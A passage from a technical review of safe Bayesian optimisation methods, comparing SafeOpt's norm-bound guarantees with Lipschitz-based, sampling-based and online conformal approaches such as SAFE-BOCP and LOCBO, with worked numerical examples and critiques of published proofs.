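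Trials at one input reveal less about inputs farther away. Suppose S₀ contains a single input, whose score is known almost exactly to be 0.8 after many trials. The prior mean is 0.5, the prior standard deviation is 0.2, and the algorithm is the variant without Λ. The GP formulas then certify inputs up to 0.45 length scales away with β = 2, but only up to 0.20 with β = 5. On a grid with a spacing of 0.25 length scales, the search can move to the next point at β = 2, but at β = 5 it can never leave the first one, however many more trials it runs there.

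A finer grid would let this search continue, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of tuning parameters. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt impractical with more than about three parameters.

### Tests of fixed and proved factors

Practitioners have mostly avoided the problem by fixing β at a small number. Fiedler and colleagues report that published implementations have used 2, 3 and 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 in a 2016 study of quadrotors, which Stenger and colleagues credit with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics.

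In the test by Fiedler and colleagues described earlier, f went outside its β = 2 intervals in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets for each function. The functions had a known norm of 10, and each data set held 100 readings with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The GP used the correct kernel and length scale, so a poor choice of either cannot explain the failures.

They ran SafeOpt itself to find out whether such failures lead to unsafe trials. They set each function's safety threshold slightly below its average score, so that some inputs were safe and others were not. The Lipschitz constant was the function's steepest slope plus 10 per cent. The table gives the results for 100 functions with 10,000 runs each. The proved factor used δ = 1 per cent, and the true norm was 10. Final performance is 0 per cent if the recommended input only just meets the threshold and 100 per cent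 if it is the best input. The last row is for LoSBO, a variant that does not use the norm for safety.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Proved factor, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Proved factor, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
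| Proved factor, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The figure of 2,862 unsafe runs in 10,000 with β = 2 is for the worst function. The average over all functions is much lower, about 4 per cent, but the rate for any one function can be far from that average.

In the row for B = 2.5, a norm bound four times too small led to unsafe trials in 0.859 per cent of runs on average. That average is below δ = 1 per cent, but the theorem's 1 per cent limit applies to every function that satisfies its assumptions, and on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe.

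With the true norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the theorem would have allowed 10,000. The proved factor is therefore wider than these functions required, and the extra width kept nearly a third of the runs from starting. With a norm bound twice the true value, more than two thirds never started.

Even the true norm does not help if the kernel is wrong. In a further test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1 per cent. With the wrong length scale, f may not have a finite norm under the kernel, and then no value of B is large enough.

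### Why the norm bound is hard to know

For common kernels, the RKHS norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. Even an engineer who knows a machine well does not know how much its performance oscillates across all possible controller settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that they know of no way to derive an upper bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge.

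Data do not provide an upper bound on the norm either. Any finite set of exact scores gives a lower bound, which is the norm of the smoothest function that passes through them. For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.3 at inputs half a length scale apart imply that the norm is at least 4.1. It could still be 10 or more, because f may have a sharp drop that no trial has come near.

In safe optimisation, the roughest part of f is often the part that the algorithm must avoid. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a number a at each step. The system slowly settles when a = 0.9999 but moves away exponentially when a = 1.0001. At the edge of stability, a tiny change in a tuning parameter can therefore cause a huge change in performance, which makes the norm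 of f large. Although f may be quite smooth in the safe region, B has to cover the unsafe region as well.

When even one unsafe trial is too many, the user cannot start with a small B and widen the intervals after violations. Choosing an enormous B as a precaution leads to the stalled runs in the table, and users have no typical values for judging what counts as enormous. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B at all in safety-critical applications.

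### A slope limit instead of the norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is their alternative. It replaces the norm bound with a limit on the size of the noise, E, and relies on the Lipschitz constant Λ that SafeOpt already uses. After a reading y at input x, the algorithm adds to the safe set every input x′ with

y − E − Λd(x, x′) ≥ h

If no reading y exceeds the true score f(x) by more than E, then f(x) ≥ y − E, and the Lipschitz condition extends this lower bound to nearby inputs. The GP only decides which safe input to try next, so a wrong kernel or a small β can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. The user can even change β during a run. If E and the Lipschitz constant are valid bounds, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

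LoSBO was the best method in the table on every measure. It chose trials with β = 2, which would have been too risky in SafeOpt, and almost every run started. But the Lipschitz constant in these tests came from the function itself, which a real user cannot see. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues object that both limits are usually unknown and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Their example of a system at the edge of stability supports this objection, because a sudden change in performance makes Λ large too.

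The limit on the noise can also be a problem, because the noise in the running example is normal and so has no maximum. Suppose the engineer sets E to 0.15, three standard deviations. A reading of 0.80 at the candidate then lets the engineer certify inputs within 0.025 of it, half the distance that SafeOpt reaches with β = 2. Over 200 readings, the chance that at least one exceeds the true score by more than 0.15 is about 24 per cent. Such a reading does not always lead to an unsafe trial, but because it can occur, the method no longer guarantees safety.

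Where the noise has a maximum, that maximum can vary with the input, which handles the uneven noise that caused the surrogate's errors in the first section. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* keeps SafeOpt's structure but builds confidence intervals for more general kinds of noise.

Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no guarantee of eventually finding a good input. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly on some functions, although they found none in their experiments. Another variant, LoS-GP-UCB, maximises μ + βs over the certified regions around past trials instead of over a grid, so it can handle more tuning parameters.

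### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm in the formula but estimate it during the run. The obvious estimate is the norm of the GP's posterior mean, which the algorithm can compute exactly. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) found that this estimate approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would make the intervals too narrow. They train a neural network to predict the true norm from the estimate and the density of the trials.

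The network's prediction comes with no guarantee, so the method checks it against many random functions that fit the readings so far, up to noise. B must be at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. B is then an upper bound on the true norm with high probability, provided the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions. This condition, which the data cannot confirm, replaces the assumption of a known norm bound.

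The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues instead assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The algorithm ranks the random functions by norm, discards some with the largest norms and sets B to the largest remaining norm. With their settings of 1,000 random functions and a 10 per cent chance of underestimating the norm, it can discard nearly 80. If it used a higher B in an earlier round, it keeps that value.

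They tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for two of them. In a separate example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt ran unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the best input in time with B = 25. The new method found the best input without any unsafe trials. It also kept a real pendulum balanced through 30 trials while improving its controller.

Part of the improvement comes from estimating a separate norm for each small region around past trials. A region's intervals can be narrower if the rough part of f lies outside it. Each region can also have its own fine grid. In two simulated robot tasks, with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt barely explored even with a small norm bound because its grid was too coarse. The regional method improved the robots' performance in both tasks.

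The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With a 10 per cent chance of underestimating the norm and δ = 1 per cent, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of only 89 per cent. The theorem also assumes that f resembles the random functions, whose norms depend on choices such as the range of their coefficients. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on f. The probability is therefore an average over functions, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds for each function with a small enough norm.

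*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tests whether the error bound computed from an estimated norm holds across a fine grid, for a function fitted to 50 data points.

### Sampling whole functions

A method that has to assume it can generate functions like f may not need the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* builds confidence sets directly from such functions. The user chooses a set of basic shapes and a distribution for their coefficients. The algorithm draws coefficients and noise at random, then adjusts each function as little as possible so that it matches the readings minus that noise. L(x) and U(x) are the lowest and highest values of the sampled functions at x. The method has no width factor, and drawing more functions widens the interval.

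The intervals can have any shape, and they can cover functions with sudden jumps, which most GPs handle badly. But computing them can take many sampled functions. In an example with 1,000 grid points, the standard theory required 21,338 functions to keep the chance of f leaving its intervals below 10 per cent, though only 41 of them touched the edge of the intervals at any point. A second method, which counts the functions that touch the edge after sampling and adjusts the requirement, stopped with 674 functions and gave narrower intervals over most of the grid.

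This approach replaces the norm bound with the assumption that f, given the data, follows the same distribution as the sampled functions. Even with the right shapes and coefficients, the adjusted functions do not in general follow the Bayesian posterior, so the user has to assume separately that f follows their distribution. How the method performs when this assumption is wrong remains a question for future work.

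Its guarantee also applies to each round separately, while SafeOpt's covers the whole run. The paper's test on a real pendulum lasted 20 rounds and had no unsafe trials. But at the 10 per cent level used in most of its experiments, the theory would allow f to leave the intervals in two of 20 rounds on average. A guarantee for the whole run would require a much lower level in each round, which would mean sampling many more functions and using wider intervals.

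## Widening in response to observed safety violations

Online conformal prediction widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them slightly after each hit. The user therefore does not have to assume a norm bound, a Lipschitz constant or a distribution over whole functions for f before the first trial. An optimiser built on this rule can limit the share of unsafe trials for any f, but it cannot rule them out.

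### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the rule in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let θₜ be the coverage level that the method aims for in round t. At θₜ = 0.9, the interval is just wide enough to have covered 90 per cent of the model's past errors. Once the outcome is known, the method updates the level:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(errₜ − α)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the target miss rate, and η is the update rate. With α = 10 per cent and η = 0.05, a miss raises the level by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so the level stays steady only if about one round in ten is a miss.

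Adding up the updates over T rounds shows why this works. If M is the number of misses, then θ_{T+1} − θ₁ = η(M − αT), and dividing by ηT gives

M/T − α = (θ_{T+1} − θ₁) / (ηT)

When the level is above 1, the interval contains every possible value, so the next round is a hit and the level falls. When the level is below 0, the interval is empty, so the next round is a miss and the level rises. Each step is smaller than η, so the level always stays between −η and 1 + η. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

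The argument uses no probability, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the data or an optimiser chooses the inputs.

The guarantee is weaker for short runs. Starting from θ₁ = 0.9, the level can rise by at most 0.1 + η. With η = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the miss rate over 200 rounds could be as high as 20.5 per cent. With η = 0.05, the limit is 11.5 per cent. But a large η makes the intervals swing between too narrow and too wide, and Gibbs and Candès advise considering both effects when choosing it.

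The rule was tested on daily stock-market volatility with a 90 per cent coverage target. Coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below the target during the 2008 financial crisis when the intervals used a fixed level, but stayed close to it when they were adaptive.

Later work made the rule more flexible. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a similar bound for update rates that shrink over time. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) replaces the count of misses with any bounded loss. It also lets the width be a nonlinear function of θ, so the width can grow slowly at first and then very fast.

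### From violations to a width factor

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) applied the rule to safe optimisation in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, chooses trials as SafeOpt does but sets β from the safety violations so far. In its basic version, the experimenter learns with certainty after each trial whether the input was safe.

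The user sets a number of rounds T and a limit α on the share of unsafe trials. The algorithm keeps a running excess of violations, eₜ, which starts at some e₁ below 1:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + η(errₜ − a)

Now errₜ is 1 if the trial was unsafe, and a is an internal target slightly stricter than α. The excess determines the width factor:

βₜ = Φ⁻¹((1 + eₜ)/2), with eₜ first cut off at 0 and 1

With this β, a normal distribution has a share eₜ of its probability within β standard deviations of the mean. An excess of 0.5 gives β = 0.67, and 0.95 gives β = 1.96. At an excess of 1 or more, β is infinite, so no lower bound reaches the threshold and the algorithm can only try inputs in the starting set S₀.

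### Why the violation rate stays within the limit

The internal target is

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η) / (T − 1)

To see why this is the right value, let V be the number of unsafe trials in the run and τ the round of the last one. The excess in round τ must have been below 1, because otherwise the algorithm would have chosen from S₀. The other V − 1 unsafe trials came earlier, so

e₁ + η(V − 1 − a(τ − 1)) < 1

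Solving for V, and using τ ≤ T, gives

V < 1 + (1 − e₁)/η + a(T − 1) = αT

The share of unsafe trials is therefore below α in every run. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit from the largest value the excess can reach. Neither proof assumes anything about f beyond the safety of S₀.

Both proofs require a ≥ 0, since the excess has to fall during safe rounds. With η = 2 and e₁ = 0, this means αT must be at least 1.5. Zhang and colleagues' theorem cannot hold if αT is below 1, although they state it for any α above zero. With a limit of 0.5 per cent over 100 rounds, for example, a single unsafe trial exceeds the limit, and the algorithm starts with a finite β that may permit one.

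### A few steps of the algorithm

With T = 100, α = 10 per cent, η = 2 and e₁ = 0, the internal target is (10 − 1 − 0.5)/99, or 8.6 per cent. An unsafe trial raises the excess by 1.83, and a safe one lowers it by 0.17. The table shows a run in which only the first trial is unsafe. In the last column, the candidate's mean is fixed at 0.8 and its standard deviation at 0.05.

| Round | Excess | β | Candidate's lower bound |
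|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 to 6 | 1.83, falling to 1.14 | ∞ | None: only S₀ is allowed |
| 7 | 0.97 | 2.17 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 13 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.80 |

The algorithm stays in S₀ for five rounds and then accepts riskier inputs. By round 11 it would accept an input with a mean of 0.62 and the same standard deviation, although that input would have a 34 per cent chance of being unsafe even if the surrogate were correct. At β = 0 it accepts any input whose estimated score reaches the threshold. A starting excess of 0.95 would avoid such a risky first trial, because it gives β = 1.96. It would also raise the internal target to 9.1 per cent.

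A smaller update rate makes β change more gradually but requires a stricter internal target. The target falls to 4.0 per cent with η = 0.2 and becomes negative with η = 0.05.

The excess can fall below zero, which allows more unsafe trials before the algorithm retreats. If the first 50 rounds are all safe, the next six can all be unsafe. The limit also applies only to the full run. Two of the first seven trials can be unsafe, so an experimenter who stops there may have a violation rate of 29 per cent.

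The limit on violations gives only a weak bound on utility. Outside S₀, every unsafe trial is a miss, because the algorithm required L(x) ≥ h. But a miss with a score above the threshold counts as no violation and widens nothing, so the algorithm does not control how often f(x) falls below L(x). For a monotone utility, the bound that does follow uses the threshold instead:

average of u(xₜ, f(xₜ)) ≥ average of u(xₜ, h) − α(u_max − u_min)

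With u = f, each safe trial scores at least 0.6 and each unsafe one at least 0, so limiting unsafe trials to 10 per cent guarantees an average score of at least 0.54.

### When the safety feedback is noisy

Noise can make an unsafe input look safe, so the algorithm could miss violations. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as unsafe unless its reading exceeds the threshold by a margin. They choose the margin so that the noise in a single reading exceeds it with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T), where T is the number of trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, the noise then never exceeds the margin during the run, and the algorithm counts every unsafe trial as unsafe.

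With noise of 0.05, T = 100 and δ = 10 per cent, the margin is 0.154. A reading must reach 0.754 to count as safe, so 18 per cent of trials at an input with a true score of 0.8 cause a false alarm.

False alarms can also occur in S₀, which invalidates a step in the published proof that assumes the algorithm records no violations while β is infinite. The result still holds by the argument from the last unsafe trial. If the algorithm caught all the earlier unsafe trials, the excess before the last one was at least as high as the proof requires, and false alarms can only have raised it.

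False alarms can trap the search. With the settings above and an internal target of 8.6 per cent, the excess tends to fall during a retreat only if fewer than 8.6 per cent of readings in S₀ trigger an alarm. That requires a starting input with a true score of about 0.82, far above the safety threshold of 0.6.

The user also needs to know how likely large noise values are. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from noise samples, but the margin depends on an event with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Their formula requires more than 1.3 million samples for 95 per cent confidence in the estimate.

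### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on synthetic functions, film recommendations and a simulated chemical reactor. In the synthetic tests, the wrong kernel had a length scale three times too long. The optimality ratio is the objective at the recommended input divided by the best safe value.

| Test | Limit on violations | SafeOpt | SAFE-BOCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, right kernel and valid norm bound, 20 rounds | 10% | No violations, ratio about 83% | Within the limit, ratio 84.5% |
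| Synthetic, wrong kernel, 20 rounds | 10% | Over the limit, with a higher ratio | Within the limit, ratio about 87.5% |
| Synthetic, wrong kernel, 50 rounds | 30% | Over 30% for much of the run, ratio 94.5% by round 25 | Within the limit, ratio 97.5% by round 20 |
| Synthetic, wrong kernel, noisy feedback, 25 rounds | 10%, with 90% probability | Met its target only when the noise was large | Within the limit at every noise level |

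SafeOpt is designed to allow no violations, regardless of the limit set for SAFE-BOCP. It achieved this with almost no loss in performance when it used the right kernel, but with the wrong one its violation rate exceeded even the limits set for SAFE-BOCP. More noise made SafeOpt safer because its width factor grows with the noise level.

The 30 per cent limit is very loose, since it permits up to 14 unsafe trials in 50. Part of SAFE-BOCP's good performance comes from this looseness. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 per cent, the algorithm spent less time in S₀ and found better inputs.

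The film test used real ratings from ten users and counted any film rated below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. Nobody knows the norm of a person's taste in films, so SafeOpt ran with a bound of 3. Over 100 recommendations per user, SafeOpt suggested films that users had rated below 4, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of such films within each limit tested. In the reactor test, a setting was unsafe if the reaction's selectivity fell below its yield. SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was large.

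### Two different promises

SafeOpt's high-probability guarantee of no unsafe trials depends on the right kernel and a large enough B. SAFE-BOCP guarantees that the share of unsafe trials stays within α for any f. This guarantee holds with certainty when feedback is exact and with probability at least 1 − δ when feedback is noisy.

Without assumptions about f, any untried input might be unsafe, so a method can guarantee zero violations only by staying in S₀. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system. SAFE-BOCP can leave S₀ without assumptions about f only because it accepts some violations.

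Limiting the share of violations is reasonable when a violation is a disappointing film, but not when a single violation can destroy the machine or kill someone. The limit also ignores severity, so a score of 0.59 counts the same as a score of 0.1. If an unsafe trial has a utility of −100, the utility bound subtracts about 10 for a 10 per cent limit, which makes the bound useless. The rule by Feldman and colleagues could limit average severity instead, but the average can stay within its limit even when one violation is disastrous.

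Zhang and colleagues introduce their problem using the example of drug trials, in which some compounds may cause side effects. But Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), who extend SAFE-BOCP in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medical ones.

### Limiting the change from a safe policy

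SAFE-BOCP reacts to violations after they happen. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), instead tries to limit each round's risk before the trial. It works with policies, which give each input a probability of being chosen. The user supplies a safe policy whose violation rate is at most α and an optimised policy that may be risky. The method caps the optimised policy's probability for each input at c times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

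Suppose the safe policy chooses from a group of unsafe inputs 5 per cent of the time, and the optimised policy does so 70 per cent of the time. The capped policy chooses them 25 per cent of the time with c = 2, and 10 per cent of the time with c = 2/3.

The algorithm does not know which inputs are unsafe, so it estimates the violation rate for each c from past trials. It gives more weight to trials that the capped policy would be more likely to repeat, and it assumes the worst outcome for the coming trial. Starting from the smallest c, it raises the cap until the estimate would exceed α. For violations counted as 0 or 1, and α up to one half, the theorem then gives

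expected violation rate ≤ α + (1 − α)ε

where ε measures how much the chosen c changes, in relative terms, when one past data point replaces another. With α = 10 per cent and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5 per cent.

The theorem requires no surrogate and no assumption about how rough f is, but it does require policies with known probabilities, conditions that stay the same over time, and exact weights. Exact weights take far too long to compute because they involve every possible ordering of the past trials, so the practical algorithm uses an approximation that the theorem does not cover.

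Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional Bayesian optimisation problem with a 40 per cent limit on violations. With the method, the violation rate stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the optimiser's randomness, while the same optimiser without it exceeded 40 per cent. The method also led to inputs that were about as good or slightly better, possibly because the optimiser wasted fewer trials on infeasible ones.

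The bound applies to the average over possible data sets. An expected violation rate of 10 per cent could mean that half of all data sets lead to a policy with no violations and the other half to one with 20 per cent. To address this, *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin that covers the largest underestimate of risk across all the candidate policies, so that choosing among them does not invalidate the guarantee. The chance of deploying a policy with a risk above α is then at most δ, but only in the limit of many rounds, so there is no firm guarantee for a run of a few dozen trials.

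### Safety relative to an outcome nobody observes

Avery and colleagues consider a different problem, in which a treatment is safe if the patient does not do much worse than under standard care. The experimenter sees how the patient does on the new treatment but never learns how the same patient would have done under standard care.

Their method uses earlier patients on standard care to compute an upper bound on the missing outcome. Ordinary conformal prediction sets this bound so that it fails with probability at most ε. The algorithm records a violation if the new treatment's result falls short of the bound by more than a chosen tolerance, and SAFE-BOCP limits the rate of these recorded violations. Some true violations go unrecorded when the bound is too low, so the method lowers the limit from α to

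α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With α = 5 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, α′ is 4.04 per cent. If the constraint involves four unobserved outcomes, each with its own 1 per cent error rate, α′ drops to about 1 per cent.

The theorem states that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α, but the proof doesn't support a claim that strong, because SAFE-BOCP limits the share of violations over a run, not the probability of a violation in each round. The formula for α′ also treats the two kinds of error as independent. If they never coincide, their rates add to 5.04 per cent in the example, so α − ε would be safer.

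The method also assumes that the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones, or that the experimenter can correct for the differences by weighting the data. With a 10 per cent limit, recorded violations in the reactor and film-rating tests stayed within the limit, and only a few were real. When Avery and colleagues used wrong weights on synthetic data, the upper bound failed more often than ε allows. The guarantee held with noisy data and poor predictions, but the margins widened and the algorithm returned to standard care more often.

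## Turning a widened set into a calibrated posterior

SAFE-BOCP uses an interval only to decide whether an input is safe to try, which requires just the lower end. To choose among the safe inputs, most optimisers average a utility over all possible scores, which requires a full probability distribution. Three methods build one from past readings by correcting the surrogate's predictive distribution for the next reading y. Two of them then convert the result into a posterior for f(x). The conversion relies on the same GP that the calibration was meant to correct, so the posterior can stay far too narrow even when the intervals for y have the right width.

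### Why one interval is not enough

Suppose an engineer knows only that a candidate's score has an 80 per cent probability of lying between 0.66 and 0.94, and the best score so far is 0.75. If the 80 per cent of probability inside the interval falls entirely below 0.75 and the other 20 per cent falls below 0.66, the expected improvement is zero. If the 80 per cent is all at 0.94 and the rest is at 1, the expected improvement is 0.20. The interval is consistent with any expected improvement from zero to 0.20.

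An upper confidence bound is easier to calibrate because it needs only one quantile. Expected improvement depends on the whole distribution above the best score so far, as does the probability of improvement, which is the chance that f(x) beats that score. Because the best score changes during the run, the distribution has to be right at many levels. In *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*, Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024) give this as a reason to calibrate every level.

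Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, point out that the usual conformal methods for GPs produce intervals at fixed levels, not a full distribution. Their first method leaves out each reading in turn, predicts it from the others and records the error in standard deviations. These errors form a predictive distribution that rises in steps, which makes it hard to use in standard Bayesian optimisation. Their second method fits a smooth curve with adjustable tails to the same errors and centres it on the GP's mean. Both methods assume noiseless readings at randomly drawn inputs, so their calibration may not hold at the inputs an optimiser picks.

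### Weighting past readings by relevance

In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) test possible readings one at a time. Their method takes four steps to decide whether a reading ŷ belongs in the set for input x.

1. Add ŷ to the data as if it were real, and update the GP.
2. Measure how well the updated GP fits each reading, using the logarithm of its predictive density.
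3. Add up the weights of all the readings that fit no better than ŷ, including ŷ itself.
4. Keep ŷ if the total exceeds α.

With nine past readings and ŷ weighted equally, each of the ten has a weight of 0.1. If α = 0.2, ŷ stays in the set when at least two past readings fit at least as badly as it does. A very surprising ŷ fits worse than every past reading, so its total is just its own weight of 0.1, and the method rejects it.

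Equal weights would be right if the next input came from the same distribution as the past ones. But an optimiser looks for better inputs than it has already tried, so Stanton and colleagues weight each reading by a density ratio, r(x), the density of likely next inputs at x divided by the density of past inputs there. This gives more weight to readings from regions where the next input is more likely to fall than past inputs were.

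These ratios are unknown because an optimiser does not draw its inputs from a stated distribution. Stanton and colleagues act as if it chose each input with probability proportional to exp(a(x)), where a(x) is the acquisition value. They draw samples from that distribution and train a classifier to distinguish these samples from past inputs. If there are equal numbers of both and the classifier gives x a 75 per cent chance of being a sampled next input, r(x) is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The acquisition values and the ratios depend on each other, so the procedure starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere and updates the two in turn.

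A high ratio at the candidate can make the set infinite. If the ratio is 3 at the candidate and 1 at each of the nine past inputs, the candidate's weight is 3/12, or 0.25. This exceeds α = 0.2, so every possible reading passes the test. No proper distribution is flat over an infinite range, so the method sets the acquisition value to zero. With expected improvement, any promising input closer to the data then ranks above the candidate.

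When the set is finite, the method spreads a probability of 1 − α evenly over it and spreads the remaining α outside it in the shape of the GP's predictive distribution. The distribution is flat inside the set because the coverage guarantee applies to the set as a whole and gives no reason to prefer one reading within it over another. However, the guarantee does not justify a flat shape either, because 80 per cent coverage would still hold if all the readings inside the set were bunched near its lower end.

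Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee does not apply to data collected by Bayesian optimisation. In a test with 64 readings and α = 12.5 per cent, estimated ratios gave nearly the same coverage as exact ones. But the inputs in that test came from two known normal distributions, which are much easier to tell apart than an optimiser's past and future choices.

To save time, the method tests only readings drawn from the GP's predictive distribution. The highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the computed set seldom extends much further than that, however overconfident the GP is.

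### Recalibrating every quantile

Deshpande and colleagues avoid density ratios by applying the online conformal rule at many probability levels at once. For each level p, the algorithm keeps a number qₜ(p), which is the level it asks the surrogate for in place of p. After each reading it updates

qₜ₊₁(p) = qₜ(p) + η(p − belowₜ)

where belowₜ is 1 if the reading was at or below the surrogate's qₜ(p) quantile and 0 otherwise.

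If the surrogate is too narrow, more than 10 per cent of readings fall below its 10 per cent quantile, and the surrogate level used for that quantile gradually decreases. Suppose it has fallen to 2.3 per cent, while the level used for the 90 per cent quantile has risen to 97.7 per cent. The central 80 per cent interval for y at the candidate then widens from 0.71–0.89 to 0.66–0.94. Interpolating between the levels gives a complete distribution.

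For any sequence of readings, the share below each quantile after T rounds differs from p by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.05 and 200 rounds, this bound is 10.5 percentage points. As with the basic rule, a larger η tightens the bound but makes the quantiles swing more widely.

Because each level has its own count, the method can correct a biased mean as well as a wrong width. If the surrogate's estimates are always too high, the numbers for the 10 and 90 per cent levels both fall, and the whole distribution shifts down.

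Separate counts can also put the quantiles in the wrong order. Deshpande and colleagues state that this cannot happen, but their proof assumes that a reading is either below the quantiles at both levels or above both. Suppose q is 0.50 for the 50 per cent level and 0.52 for the 52 per cent level, and a reading falls between the two quantiles. With η = 0.05, q rises to 0.525 for the 50 per cent level and falls to 0.496 for the 52 per cent level, so the 52 per cent quantile is now lower. Sorting the values of q would restore the order, but the bound applies to the unsorted values.

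Short runs are a bigger practical problem because the rule needs many readings to move far. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also use leave-one-out errors from the existing data. An earlier version of the work, *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021), used such errors in its experiments to rescale the GP's standard deviation. At the candidate, raising the predictive standard deviation from 0.071 to 0.110 would give the same 80 per cent interval, from 0.66 to 0.94, and keep the distribution normal. The online rule's bound does not cover this rescaling. Better calibration also may not help every optimiser. *Toward More Robust Quantile Conformal Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that it improved the search with expected improvement but not with Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each input and tries the highest.

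The corrected distribution describes the reading y rather than the true score f, which matters when readings are noisy. Suppose two inputs have the same posterior for f, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 at one and 0.12 at the other. Their 97.7 per cent quantiles for y are 0.94 and 1.06. An optimiser that ranks inputs by this quantile will choose the noisier one, although its true score is no more likely to be high. Deshpande and colleagues reply that calibration works equally well for uncertainty about f and for noise. That is true for predicting y, but the optimiser needs inputs where f is high. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the method's guarantee as applying to noiseless readings.

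### LOCBO's interval and threshold

Kim and colleagues' own algorithm, LOCBO (localized online conformal prediction-based Bayesian optimization), keeps the online counting of misses and adds a step for noise. It starts from a conformity score, which measures how well a reading agrees with the surrogate:

score(x, y) = 2Q(|y − μ(x)| / s_y(x))

Here s_y is the predictive standard deviation, √(s² + σ²), and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The score is the surrogate's probability of a reading at least as far from the mean as y. At the candidate, s_y is 0.071, so a reading of 0.7 is 1.41 standard deviations from the mean and scores 0.16.

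The interval contains every reading whose score is at least a threshold λ(x). Its ends are

L(x) = μ(x) − Q⁻¹(λ(x)/2) · s_y(x)

U(x) = μ(x) + Q⁻¹(λ(x)/2) · s_y(x)

The surrogate therefore assigns a probability of exactly λ to readings outside the interval. If the surrogate were right, setting λ equal to α would produce the target miss rate. With λ = α = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.89. Lowering the threshold λ widens the interval, and at λ = 0.0455 it extends two predictive standard deviations on each side, from 0.66 to 0.94.

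The threshold is the sum of a constant c and a function g that varies with the input. After the trial at xₜ, both change:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + η(α − errₜ)

gₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − ρη)gₜ(x) + η(α − errₜ) · κ exp(−|x − xₜ|² / l²)

A miss (errₜ = 1) now means a reading outside the interval. The constant κ sets the strength of the local adjustment, and l, which is separate from the length scale of the surrogate's kernel, sets how far it spreads. ρ makes old adjustments fade. The update rate η shrinks over the run.

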